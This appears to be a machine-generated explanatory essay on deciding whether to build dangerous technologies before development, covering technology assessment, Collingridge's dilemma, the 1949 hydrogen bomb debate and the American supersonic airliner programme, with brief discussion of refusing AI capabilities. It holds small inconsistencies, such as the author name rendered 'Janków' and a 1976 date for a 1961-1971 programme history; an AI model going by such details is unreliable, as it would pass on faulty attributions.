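# Deciding whether to build dangerous AI capabilities before development begins

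## What it means to decide before a technology is built

Most technology regulation deals with things that already exist. A manufacturer brings a drug or an aircraft to an authority, which tests it and sets the terms of its use. Occasionally, a government, a company or a group of scientists considers beforehand whether anyone should build a technology at all. Scientific advisers to the US government faced that question over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the US Congress faced it over a supersonic airliner. In 2026, AI companies and legislators face it over models that nobody has yet trained. The answer is a go or no-go decision, which settles whether a project may proceed rather than how to carry it out.

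Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, meant to inform a decision about that technology. Joseph Coates gave it its first formal definition in 1976, according to the International Association for Impact Assessment, and emphasised consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". A dozen European institutions later compared their experience of such studies in a project called TAMI. The introduction to the project's results, edited by Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas for the Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research academy, uses the example of a bridge. An engineer planning the bridge works out how to span the river, while an assessor asks whether people need a crossing there and whether a ferry would serve them better. The assessor compares types of bridge only if the type affects the answer.

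Technology assessment began in the United States in the 1960s, when worry about pesticides and other new products had begun to temper the post-war enthusiasm for science. Its premise, according to Anderson's *Choosing Our Technological Futures* (2025), is that a technology is a social choice, which a society can slow, modify or stop. Congress founded the first institution for it, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Economists were meanwhile refining cost-benefit analysis, which expresses effects in money and leaves out those that have no price. Technology assessors included political and ethical effects, which meant they could not sum up their results in a single figure.

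They also tried to forecast how the technology would develop and, from that, how society would change in response. In the 1970s researchers tested whether anyone can do this. They went back to the early days of a known technology, used only the information available at the time, and asked whether an assessment would have caught later problems, such as nuclear power stations producing waste with no long-term store. Anderson concludes, without much enthusiasm, that these exercises became another way of doing history, whether or not they improved anyone's forecasts.

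### Five moments at which someone can refuse

A technology can be refused at several points before it is built, and refusal means something different at each. Comparing an AI model with a nuclear reactor helps explain these points because the reactor's stages are more familiar. The closest equivalent in AI to constructing a reactor is the training run that produces a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. A company plans and pays for this run in advance as one continuous effort. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns from a vast body of data.

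| Moment | Refusing a reactor | Refusing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Before research | A funder turns down the physics experiments | A laboratory declines to study a training method |
| Before development | A government declines to pay for a design and prototype | A company drops a model from its plans |
| Before construction | An authority withholds the building permit | A company or regulator keeps the training run from starting |
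| Before operation or release | An authority withholds the licence to load fuel | A company keeps the finished model from customers |
| After harm | A government shuts the plant | A company withdraws the model, if nobody has copied it |

Refusing causes greater losses at each later moment in the table. A funder who turns down an experiment disappoints a few researchers, while a government that refuses to fuel a finished reactor writes off the whole plant. A project can also pass several of these moments without anyone deciding whether it should continue. To prevent that, an institution can set up a gate, a point at which work stops until a named person or body decides that it may continue. A moratorium is broader. It halts a whole kind of work, by agreement or by order, for a set time or until certain conditions hold.

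Much AI policy concentrates on the moment before release, when companies and government institutes test a finished model. David Janků argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), that this is too late for some dangers. A developer trying to build a more capable model may discover only through its own tests that it has built a dangerous one. Even if the developer doesn't release the model, someone could steal or leak it; Janků cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. He wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop. The argument about theft is sound, but the proposal requires someone to recognise that a system would be dangerous before it can be examined.

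### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the standard statement of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him and applies the point to AI.

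*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests Collingridge's dilemma against later experience, explains that a young technology's effects are hard to predict because the technology is still changing. Its effects appear only after firms have turned it into products and people have adjusted their habits to it. By then, owners, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it, which makes it harder to control. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), draw further obstacles to control from Collingridge's work. Competitors focus on improving one version of a technology and stop looking at alternatives. Experts commissioned by large organisations tend to be optimistic about those organisations' projects. Large units that take years to build and need special infrastructure are cheap to run at scale but very costly to correct.

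Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would be easy to discover and undo. He did not conclude that control is hopeless or ask for better forecasts. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and where nobody knows that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also wanted to keep several technical options available at once. Economists would call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

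This advice gives decision-makers a reason not to build a technology even when they cannot predict harm from it. If a step is irreversible and nobody can say what will follow, the irreversibility alone counts against taking it. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small increments. The same reasoning favours a moratorium over a permanent ban, since a ban that is hard to repeal also removes options. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge did not address who counts as affected by a technology or how those people can gain influence over the decision.

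The severity of the dilemma varies a great deal. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, it is mild when a new machine causes harm in a familiar way. Engineers can estimate the fumes from a new engine before they know much else about it, because the chemistry of combustion has not changed. In research, knowledge is weakest because nobody has yet disturbed the natural process in question, but control is strong because a few public funders pay for much of the work and the researchers mostly know one another. In the 1970s, scientists halted early gene-splicing experiments while they assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cautions that this outcome does not prove the assessment was sound, since it may have been a ritual before a gamble that happened to succeed.

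The article places AI among the hard cases, as one of several technologies with a single name but no clear boundary. A rule on "AI" will cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and developers can avoid it by making small changes, as researchers did with clumsy laws against cloning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, restates Collingridge's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, while acting early may entrench measures that do not work. The bare version of Collingridge's formula omits the risk of entrenching such measures, so early action seems easy, with the only drawback being how little is known about the technology's effects.

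### Judging whether an assessment mattered

If a project is dropped after advisers recommend against it, their advice may not be the reason. The TAMI participants were cautious about claiming such influence, even though they gave this kind of advice for a living and had every reason to say it mattered.

The participants defined the impact of an assessment as any change in what the relevant people know, think or do about a technological issue, and distinguished three kinds. An assessment can raise knowledge, for example by showing a parliament a technical alternative it had not considered. It can form attitudes, by putting a neglected danger on the political agenda or getting deadlocked opponents talking again. It can also prompt action, such as a new research programme, a new way of making the decision or a law. The participants then split each kind by whether it concerned the science, the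 social conflict around it or the policy. This gave nine types of impact, to which they assigned 21 roles drawn from their own practice and existing case studies. Halting a project falls under only one of the nine types, decisions taken. An assessment that stopped nothing may still have changed what a government knew, which can matter years later.

Assessors also have less control over action than over the other kinds of impact. They have methods for producing knowledge and organising debate, but none for making a parliament vote, and the TAMI participants thought it would be illegitimate for them to try. The Europäische Akademie volume reports "scarce evidence" of direct impact on decisions. This is partly because a study is only one of many influences on a decision, and partly because politicians read selectively. Earlier interviews with assessors and their clients found that policy makers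 used the studies to understand a problem better, but seldom to decide what to do. In a negotiation, they might also use a study to support a position they already held.

Nobody can directly observe whether an assessment made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A government that cancels an aircraft after a critical report may have been about to cancel it anyway for lack of money. Refusing to build a technology also removes some of the evidence about whether the refusal was wise, because the predicted danger never gets the chance to occur. The best available evidence is circumstantial: whether decision makers changed their position after receiving the advice, whether they gave its reasons as their own, and whether they had other motives strong enough to produce the same result.

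### What there is to refuse in AI

In most past cases, the decision was whether to build a single thing with a purpose, such as a bomb or a reactor. AI is different because one training run produces many capabilities together. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or carrying out AI research. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in the scores of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, across many tests. Some capabilities are unplanned, and a developer may discover them only by testing.

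Dangerous capabilities also do not come in a separate part of a model that engineers can leave out. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. These safeguards restrict a model that already exists. Anyone who wants to refuse a capability before it exists has to refuse something that leads to it, and there are four candidates.

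The bluntest way to decide in advance is to limit scale. A government or company can decline to train any model above a certain size or amount of computing power, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Scale is also easy to observe. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that large-scale pretraining made AI development visible to regulators, who could deal with a few big companies and leave ordinary users alone. That advantage shrinks if new capabilities come from other techniques. A limit on scale also means giving up useful capabilities along with harmful ones.

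A narrower option is to leave out the training data that a dangerous skill depends on. A developer can do this when the skill depends on a recognisable body of writing, such as technical papers on pathogens. It is much less promising for a skill like finding software flaws, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

A developer can instead refuse a training method. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. A company could decline to train a model this way on long tasks that the model carries out alone, and Janků points to an existing proposal for regulating AI agents that plan over long periods. Inspectors enforcing such a rule would need to see what happens inside a training run, whereas enforcing a limit on scale requires little more than measuring the run's size.

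Finally, people can withhold permission to use a capability. For example, they may accept that a model is able to do AI research but not let it do any, because they fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little human direction. A permission is easy to reverse, as Collingridge wanted, since whoever controls it can grant it for a month and then take it back. But the capability still exists, and the refusal holds only while people who respect the refusal have the model, so Janków's worry about theft applies in full.

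These refusals happen at different stages. A developer has to settle the model's scale and most of its data before pretraining starts, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. It can choose or drop later training methods after examining the pretrained model, and it can decide on permissions once the finished model is available for testing.

### Questions to put to each case

A bomb, an airliner and an AI model have little in common as machines, but we can compare the decisions about them by asking the same questions of each. Who assessed the technology, and did they stand to gain from it? At what stage did they assess it, and how much had others already spent? Did they rely on experiments, calculation, analogy with something older, or judgement alone? Did anyone who heard the advice have the power to refuse, and could someone else overrule that refusal? Which rival, if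 any, might have gone ahead regardless, and how much did the people deciding know about that rival? Finally, what happened to the project, and how much did the assessment influence that outcome?

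## The advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had expected this to take four or five years after the war. Herbert York, who later became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, noted in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The news still shocked Washington. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super".

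An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. In the Super, a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Deuterium is cheap, so once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could make the bomb as large as an aircraft or ship could carry. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 but had done little about it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) cites a recollection by Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the weapon, that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, none for longer than eight months. The government therefore faced the decision before it had spent much on the weapon.

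In early October, Lewis Strauss called for a hydrogen bomb effort on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, made the same case to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The Commission then turned to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Commission asked the panel whether the country would use a hydrogen bomb if it had one, what the project would cost, and whether one hydrogen bomb would be worth two, five or fifty existing weapons.

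### The report of 30 October 1949

Eight of the nine members met in Washington over a weekend. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. The committee heard from a diplomat, two physicists and several senior officers. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the weapon's chief value would be "psychological".

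In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) generally favored a stronger nuclear weapons program. It wanted the Commission to consider producing more fissionable material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also supported the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its yield. The Super was the only weapon it refused to support, and none of the eight members would endorse developing it with high priority.

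The committee's technical judgement was fairly favourable to the project. Its members said the remaining work was to produce tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen needed to start the reaction, reduce large gaps in the theory, and engineer and test designs. They thought an "imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later suspected Oppenheimer of overstating the technical difficulties because he objected to the weapon on moral grounds, and York cited this estimate to show otherwise. The committee could not say whether a Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs would.

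It also described a difficulty that other technologies share. Only a full test would add much confidence that a given design worked, and conditions inside the bomb were too unfamiliar for theory to settle the question. To find out whether the Super was possible, a government would have to build one and explode it, and by then it would have the weapon. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, had told his staff in 1945 that "only by building something do you actually finally determine feasibility." With such a technology, a government must decide whether to develop it before knowing whether it will work.

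The difficulty applied mainly to whether the bomb would work, and much less to how much damage a working bomb would do. Physicists could calculate the energy, estimate the area destroyed, and even improve some estimates of harm on paper. In early November the Commission warned that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but before the end of the month Strauss reported that new studies put the number at many hundreds.

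### Two ways of refusing

The members disagreed over what kind of refusal to recommend. James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority's statement, which Oppenheimer and four others signed. They wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce the weapon. They argued that its only advantage over an atomic bomb was that it could devastate a vast area at one blow, so using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not think an American programme would deter a Soviet one, and they believed that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the United States could set an example that limited "the totality of war".

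Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, condemned the weapon more harshly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their recommendation was softer. They wanted the president to pair his refusal with an invitation to other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors. It was hard to assess whether a Super was feasible without building and exploding one, so a country would have to test it before relying on it, and existing instruments would very probably detect the test or the preparations for it.

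Galison and Bernstein find both statements incomplete. Fermi and Rabi made the refusal conditional, which implied that the United States would need the hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union built one. Yet they also wrote that the United States could retaliate adequately with atomic bombs. The majority did not challenge them. None of the eight explained why they had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and turned against it only when others demanded fast work.

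### The case for going ahead

The Commission was also divided. On 9 November its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum from all five commissioners, published as *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). They agreed that the bomb had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in a similar time, and that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth nevertheless recommended against development "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb if that failed. Dean thought it was a mistake to renounce a weapon before anyone understood it precisely or had carefully assessed its military value.

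Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. His argument rested on option value. He wrote that a decision not to proceed was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed, and he asked for an early review of any decision not to proceed.

Strauss answered it two weeks later in his own *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He argued that if the president announced that the country would not build the Super and then changed his mind during a crisis, Moscow might take the reversal as a statement of hostile intent. A public refusal can therefore be diplomatically risky to reverse, even when it is easy to reverse in the laboratory.

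Strauss argued mainly that the United States should be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that renouncing the weapon unilaterally might leave the Soviet Union as its only owner. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to hold back on moral grounds. He thought the bomb might take only about two years to perfect, so a Soviet project begun some years earlier could be close to completion. He also reminded Truman that in June 1945 some of the scientists now objecting had recommended research on the same reactions.

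The moral distinction between the two kinds of bomb came under attack as well. McMahon asked Truman what difference it made whether one Super burned a thousand square miles or 143 fission bombs did. Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology and a member of the advisory committee, replied partly with arithmetic. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as its energy raised to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area:

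1,000^(2/3) = 100

Few targets were that large, and DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. Each Super would use fissionable material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed. He did not claim that atomic bombs were morally acceptable, but he asked why the country should make its moral position worse if it was already bad.

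The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They also insisted on finding out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. The United States could not find out without building the weapon, which the Joint Chiefs treated as a reason to build it, whereas the advisory committee had treated it as a reason for restraint.

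### Seven minutes with the president

Truman appointed three men to advise him: Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who favoured it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who held the deciding vote. They met only twice, on 22 December and 31 January. Acheson had talked privately with Oppenheimer but remained unconvinced. According to an associate, he asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. By late January the opposition inside the Commission was also weakening. Smyth hinted that he might now support the project, and Pike was no longer sure what he thought.

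On 31 January 1950 the three recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. They took the recommendation to Truman, who approved it in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein judge that the outcome was "virtually inevitable" by then, given Truman's inclinations and his trust in Acheson.

In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that he had directed the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" so that the Commission would not appear to have neglected the subject. Truman gave the order itself in his letter to Lilienthal (1950) the same day, directing the Commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible and forbidding it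 to release further official information.

On paper, Truman had approved an inquiry and left the decision to produce the bomb for later. The advisers wondered whether the inquiry could be kept separate from that decision. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review that Truman ordered the same day, quotes a document that questioned whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge more fundamental decisions. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to state that the president was deferring any decision on production, but he gave way when Johnson objected. William Foster, acting secretary of defense, later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had also directed work on the bomb's ordnance and the means of carrying it to begin at the same time.

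On 1 February Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and attended a 1946 conference there on the Super, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have passed on much of use about the Super, since so little was known. But the case and a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve helped persuade Truman to go further. On 10 March he secretly approved preparations for mass production of the hydrogen bomb, although nobody yet knew how to make it work.

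### What the committee could not do

The General Advisory Committee could recommend against developing the hydrogen bomb but could not prevent it. The Commission ordinarily decided on new types of weapon after consulting the Defense Department, but it thought this question too large and referred it to the president. The committee's members went home after their October meeting, while Strauss, Teller and Lawrence kept lobbying. Rabi later regretted this and complained that the other side had broken the rules. Galison and Bernstein point out that the bomb's advocates, unlike Oppenheimer, had no formal channel to the people in power and had to find informal ones.

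The opponents also could not appeal to the public. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for the president to explain his policy. When a senator let the secret slip on television and the *Washington Post* reported it on 18 November, Truman forbade officials and advising scientists to discuss it. Several of them later believed that open debate might have changed the outcome. Polls provide limited support for this view. A survey taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour of the decision and 18 per cent against, although about half the respondents would have preferred to seek agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68 per cent wanted to seek international control before proceeding, but more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail.

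The two sides disagreed most about the Soviet Union, though they knew almost nothing about its work. Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if America did, but not otherwise. The majority of his committee wrote more cautiously that it was "by no means certain" the Soviet Union would have one within a decade. Lawrence and Alvarez feared that it was already ahead, based on the reputation of one Soviet physicist, Kapitza, and on how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to match America's stock of ordinary atomic bombs. Both sides assumed a timetable, even though John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, said that American ignorance of Soviet efforts was "so nearly complete" that nobody should.

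### The tests, and what refusal would have cost

The bomb that the committee assessed was never built. By the autumn of 1950, new calculations suggested that the fusion reaction in Teller's design would die out. Estimates of the tritium it needed had also risen so far that Dean, now chairman of the Commission, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean forgoing a hundred or more ordinary ones. Early in 1951, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a different approach, using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, which made the weapon practical and comparatively cheap. The weapon arrived in less than the five years the committee had forecast, but by a route that none of its members had foreseen. Within eighteen months, DuBridge's estimate of eight atomic bombs for each Super had proved first far too low and then too high.

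York used the record of both countries' tests to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons.

| Date | Country | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | United States | George | Fusion reaction in an experimental device |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons; first large fusion explosion, from a device too bulky to use as a weapon |
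| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons from fission alone |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | A few hundred kilotons, partly from fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons, in a form suited to aircraft |
| 23 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true superbomb | A few megatons |

York imagined two worlds in which the United States held back and the Soviet Union did not. In both, the United States already had the 500-kiloton King when the Soviet Union tested Joe 4, so the test would at most have brought the Soviet Union level. Joe 4 would then have prompted a large American programme, which at the pace of the real one would have produced a test like Mike in April 1956. York thought better computers and further work on the booster could have brought that test forward to as early as September 1955. In the worst world he considered plausible, the Soviet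 superbomb still came in November 1955. A gap of a few months either way would hardly have mattered, because a country needs years to turn a successful prototype into a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them.

York thought it more likely that Soviet scientists would have taken until 1957 or 1958 to build the weapon without the Mike test to show them that a better design existed and fallout from it to analyse. At best, both countries might have delayed the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, could negotiate over it. York gave this "much less than an even chance" but thought the possibility worth a small risk.

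York makes a good case that refusal would not have been a disaster, based partly on the large stock of atomic bombs, which the committee had also relied on and wanted to enlarge. His dates are less certain. He assumed that American scientists would have found the crucial design about as fast after 1953 as they did after 1950, and that Soviet scientists would probably have needed years longer without an American example. But two men made the actual discovery when the programme had stalled, and nobody can say when someone would have had the idea otherwise. In both of York's imagined worlds, the United States still builds the bomb. He shows that it could have waited about three years at little risk, which falls well short of the majority's position that nobody should ever produce a Super.

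The evidence on when Soviet work began does not settle whether the Soviet Union would have followed an American example of restraint. York wrote that both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, after studying the subject seriously for some years. That counts against Oppenheimer's belief that the Soviet Union would abstain if America did. But York was writing while Soviet weapons records were still secret, and his range includes dates before and after Truman's announcement, so the announcement may or may not have prompted the Soviet programme. Strauss was wrong to fear that a Soviet project was near completion. The first Soviet superbomb came more than twenty months after Bravo.

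### Advisers who changed their minds

Oppenheimer and Fermi changed their positions on the Super several times, and Galison and Bernstein wrote their history largely to correct accounts that describe two fixed camps. Both men supported work on the weapon during the war and opposed it in September 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging it again, and Oppenheimer went along uneasily. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the majority's refusal, and he afterwards gave Conant's firmness as a reason. At the Saturday session of the meeting that produced the refusal, Fermi said that one must explore the weapon and decide about its use later, but on Sunday he signed the statement calling it evil.

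The bomb's supporters had changed their views about as much. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote in 1945 that he and his colleagues would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with the hydrogen bomb, but by 1948 he wanted America to have it first. Teller was the most consistent supporter, though that may not count in his favor. In 1947 Fermi had wanted a theorist of Teller's ability on the project, but one with "a high degree of pessimism" about whether it would work.

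Most of these shifts followed political events, such as the bombing of Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control and the Soviet test. The arguments of October 1949 could still be right, but the shifts make it hard to treat the committee's unanimity as settled expert opinion. Many objections faded after the breakthrough of 1951. Oppenheimer called the new design "technically sweet" and said that with such a thing "you go ahead and do it". His opponents doubted that he meant it, and his resistance to the Super became a central issue in his 1954 security hearing, after which the Commission withdrew his clearance.

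He had made one more attempt to stop the bomb in 1952, when he served with Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first full test. Like Fermi and Rabi, the panel reasoned that nobody could develop the weapon without tests, so an agreement not to test might still prevent it. The panel found no support in Washington. Truman himself wanted to postpone the test until after the presidential election, but the Commission's advisers concluded that even so short a delay would be too wasteful.

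## The American supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

The American government spent eight years on a supersonic airliner and had several formal chances to stop, whereas Truman approved the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to help pay for a supersonic transport, or SST, that would carry passengers at more than twice the speed of sound. His proposal included points at which the government could redirect or end the project, and he named three risks that might lead it to do so: engineers might fail to solve the technical problems, the aircraft might not have "satisfactory economics", or its sonic booms might cause "undue public disturbance".

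According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the project's politics, all three had happened by 1969, yet the government continued the project. Congress ended it in 1971. By then the government had spent nearly a billion dollars, and no American SST had flown.

### Why Kennedy went ahead

The economic case was weak from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, whose study had found "no economic justification for an SST program". Even the manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets.

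Fear of a foreign rival mattered more. In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner together, the Concorde. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), made the Concorde his main argument for an American supersonic airliner. Mel Horwitch recounts that Halaby told Kennedy a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs. On 4 June 1963 Pan American Airways disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes, and Kennedy announced the American programme the next day. Bugos (1976) judges in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* that without foreign competition the government might have hesitated for some time.

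American policy had helped create this rival. Bugos reports that both Britain and France would have preferred an American partner. They joined forces after the United States chose to build a faster, more advanced aircraft alone.

Some officials doubted that the race mattered. The State Department asked its ambassadors about the effect on American prestige. George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, replied that it was of "supreme unimportance" whether people could fly to Paris in two hours rather than six, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, whom Kennedy appointed to study the project's finances, supported building an SST but called it dangerous to tie its timetable to Concorde's.

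Kennedy also wanted industry to pay a quarter of the cost, with the government's share capped at $750 million. Supporters of this arrangement thought it was the best way to gauge industry's faith in the project. Within two weeks, four manufacturers told the FAA that they did not think they could take part on these terms. The government later raised its share to 90 per cent.

### Eight booms a day over Oklahoma City

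An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. They hear it along the whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom's strength by the sudden rise it causes in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal limited the boom to 1.5 psf in cruise and 2 psf during acceleration. It forecast "some scattered public reaction" at 1.5 psf and compared 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range.

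In 1964 the FAA tested how well people would tolerate sonic booms. It chose Oklahoma City, where one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing. According to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014), the agency did not ask the residents or their elected officials, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. Aircraft made eight supersonic flights a day from February to July, producing 1,253 booms. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports interviews with almost 3,000 adults at three points during the test.

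| Period in 1964 | Typical boom under the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 psf | 37% | Over 90% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

Residents made 655 complaints in the first week and more than 15,000 in all. Over 40 per cent of those interviewed believed the booms had damaged their homes, although the FAA's instruments found no significant damage to its test houses. Residents filed almost 5,000 claims for damage, mostly to glass and plaster, and received $218,000. The Air Force paid only 6 per cent of the claims. Grubb, Van Zandt and Bockholt (1967) caution in *Report on Data Retrieval and Analysis of USAF Sonic Boom Claims Files* that such decisions rested largely on the subjective judgement of claims staff, so the percentage is a poor measure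 of the real damage.

Borsky wrote that the "overwhelming majority" could accept the booms. Opponents pointed out that more than a quarter could not, even in a city so dependent on aviation. Kennedy had not said how much disturbance was "undue", so the survey could not show whether the project had met his condition.

Acceptance fell throughout the test, however, and Borsky attributed the rise in annoyance mainly to stronger booms and partly to continued exposure. Weather and practical problems kept the average booms below the scheduled 1.5 psf and later 2 psf, and no aircraft flew at night. At the end, 92 per cent of people with the most favourable attitudes to the project said they could live with the booms, compared with 57 per cent of those with the least favourable. Borsky expected most other American communities to fall between these figures.

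The FAA remained optimistic. In many of its economic forecasts it went on assuming that the SST would fly at supersonic speed over land.

### How the aircraft doubled in weight

Kennedy's proposal described an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds, no noisier at airports than existing jets and about as cheap to operate. By mid-1965 no company had submitted an acceptable design, so the government gave the companies another eighteen months. At the end of 1966 it chose Boeing, largely for a "swing wing" that changed position in flight. The machinery to hold and move the wing proved too heavy, and Boeing abandoned the idea in October 1968.

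The FAA then had three options: a less economical aircraft of the original size, a larger one with a louder boom, or cancellation. It chose the larger one, which grew to 750,000 pounds. The expected boom rose to 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf during acceleration, more than twice the strongest average in Oklahoma City. Officials had begun to disregard the boom before the swing wing failed. In October 1966, one anonymously told the *New York Times* that "we are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom".

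The engines followed the same course. The government passed over a relatively quiet design from Pratt and Whitney for a louder one from General Electric. Richard Garwin, a physicist who reviewed the project for the White House in 1969, later compared the result with the noise standard for new subsonic jets. The SST would produce 125 decibels on a scale of perceived aircraft noise, against a limit of 108. Every ten decibels means ten times the sound power, so the ratio was:

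10^((125 − 108)/10) ≈ 50

One SST would be as loud as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. Garwin also testified that whenever Boeing missed a specification, the FAA issued a new one for a less desirable aircraft. Kennedy's conditions made this easy because they conflicted. A bigger aircraft could carry enough passengers to improve its economics, but its sonic boom would be louder. The FAA could present each change as progress on one condition while falling further short of another.

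### Two reviews that the White House kept secret

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and ordered two reviews. Senior officials from several departments carried out the first. Their panel on trade found Concorde's viability "very much in doubt", because of its noise, limited range and high operating costs. Another panel doubted that the American SST could compete with subsonic jets. The panel on the environment concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the boom intolerable. It also said that water vapour from the exhaust might alter the upper atmosphere and the weather.

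Garwin led the panel of outside technical experts that conducted the second review. Its final report is dated 30 March 1969 in the Federation of American Scientists' list of Garwin's publications. The panel recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support for the prototypes.

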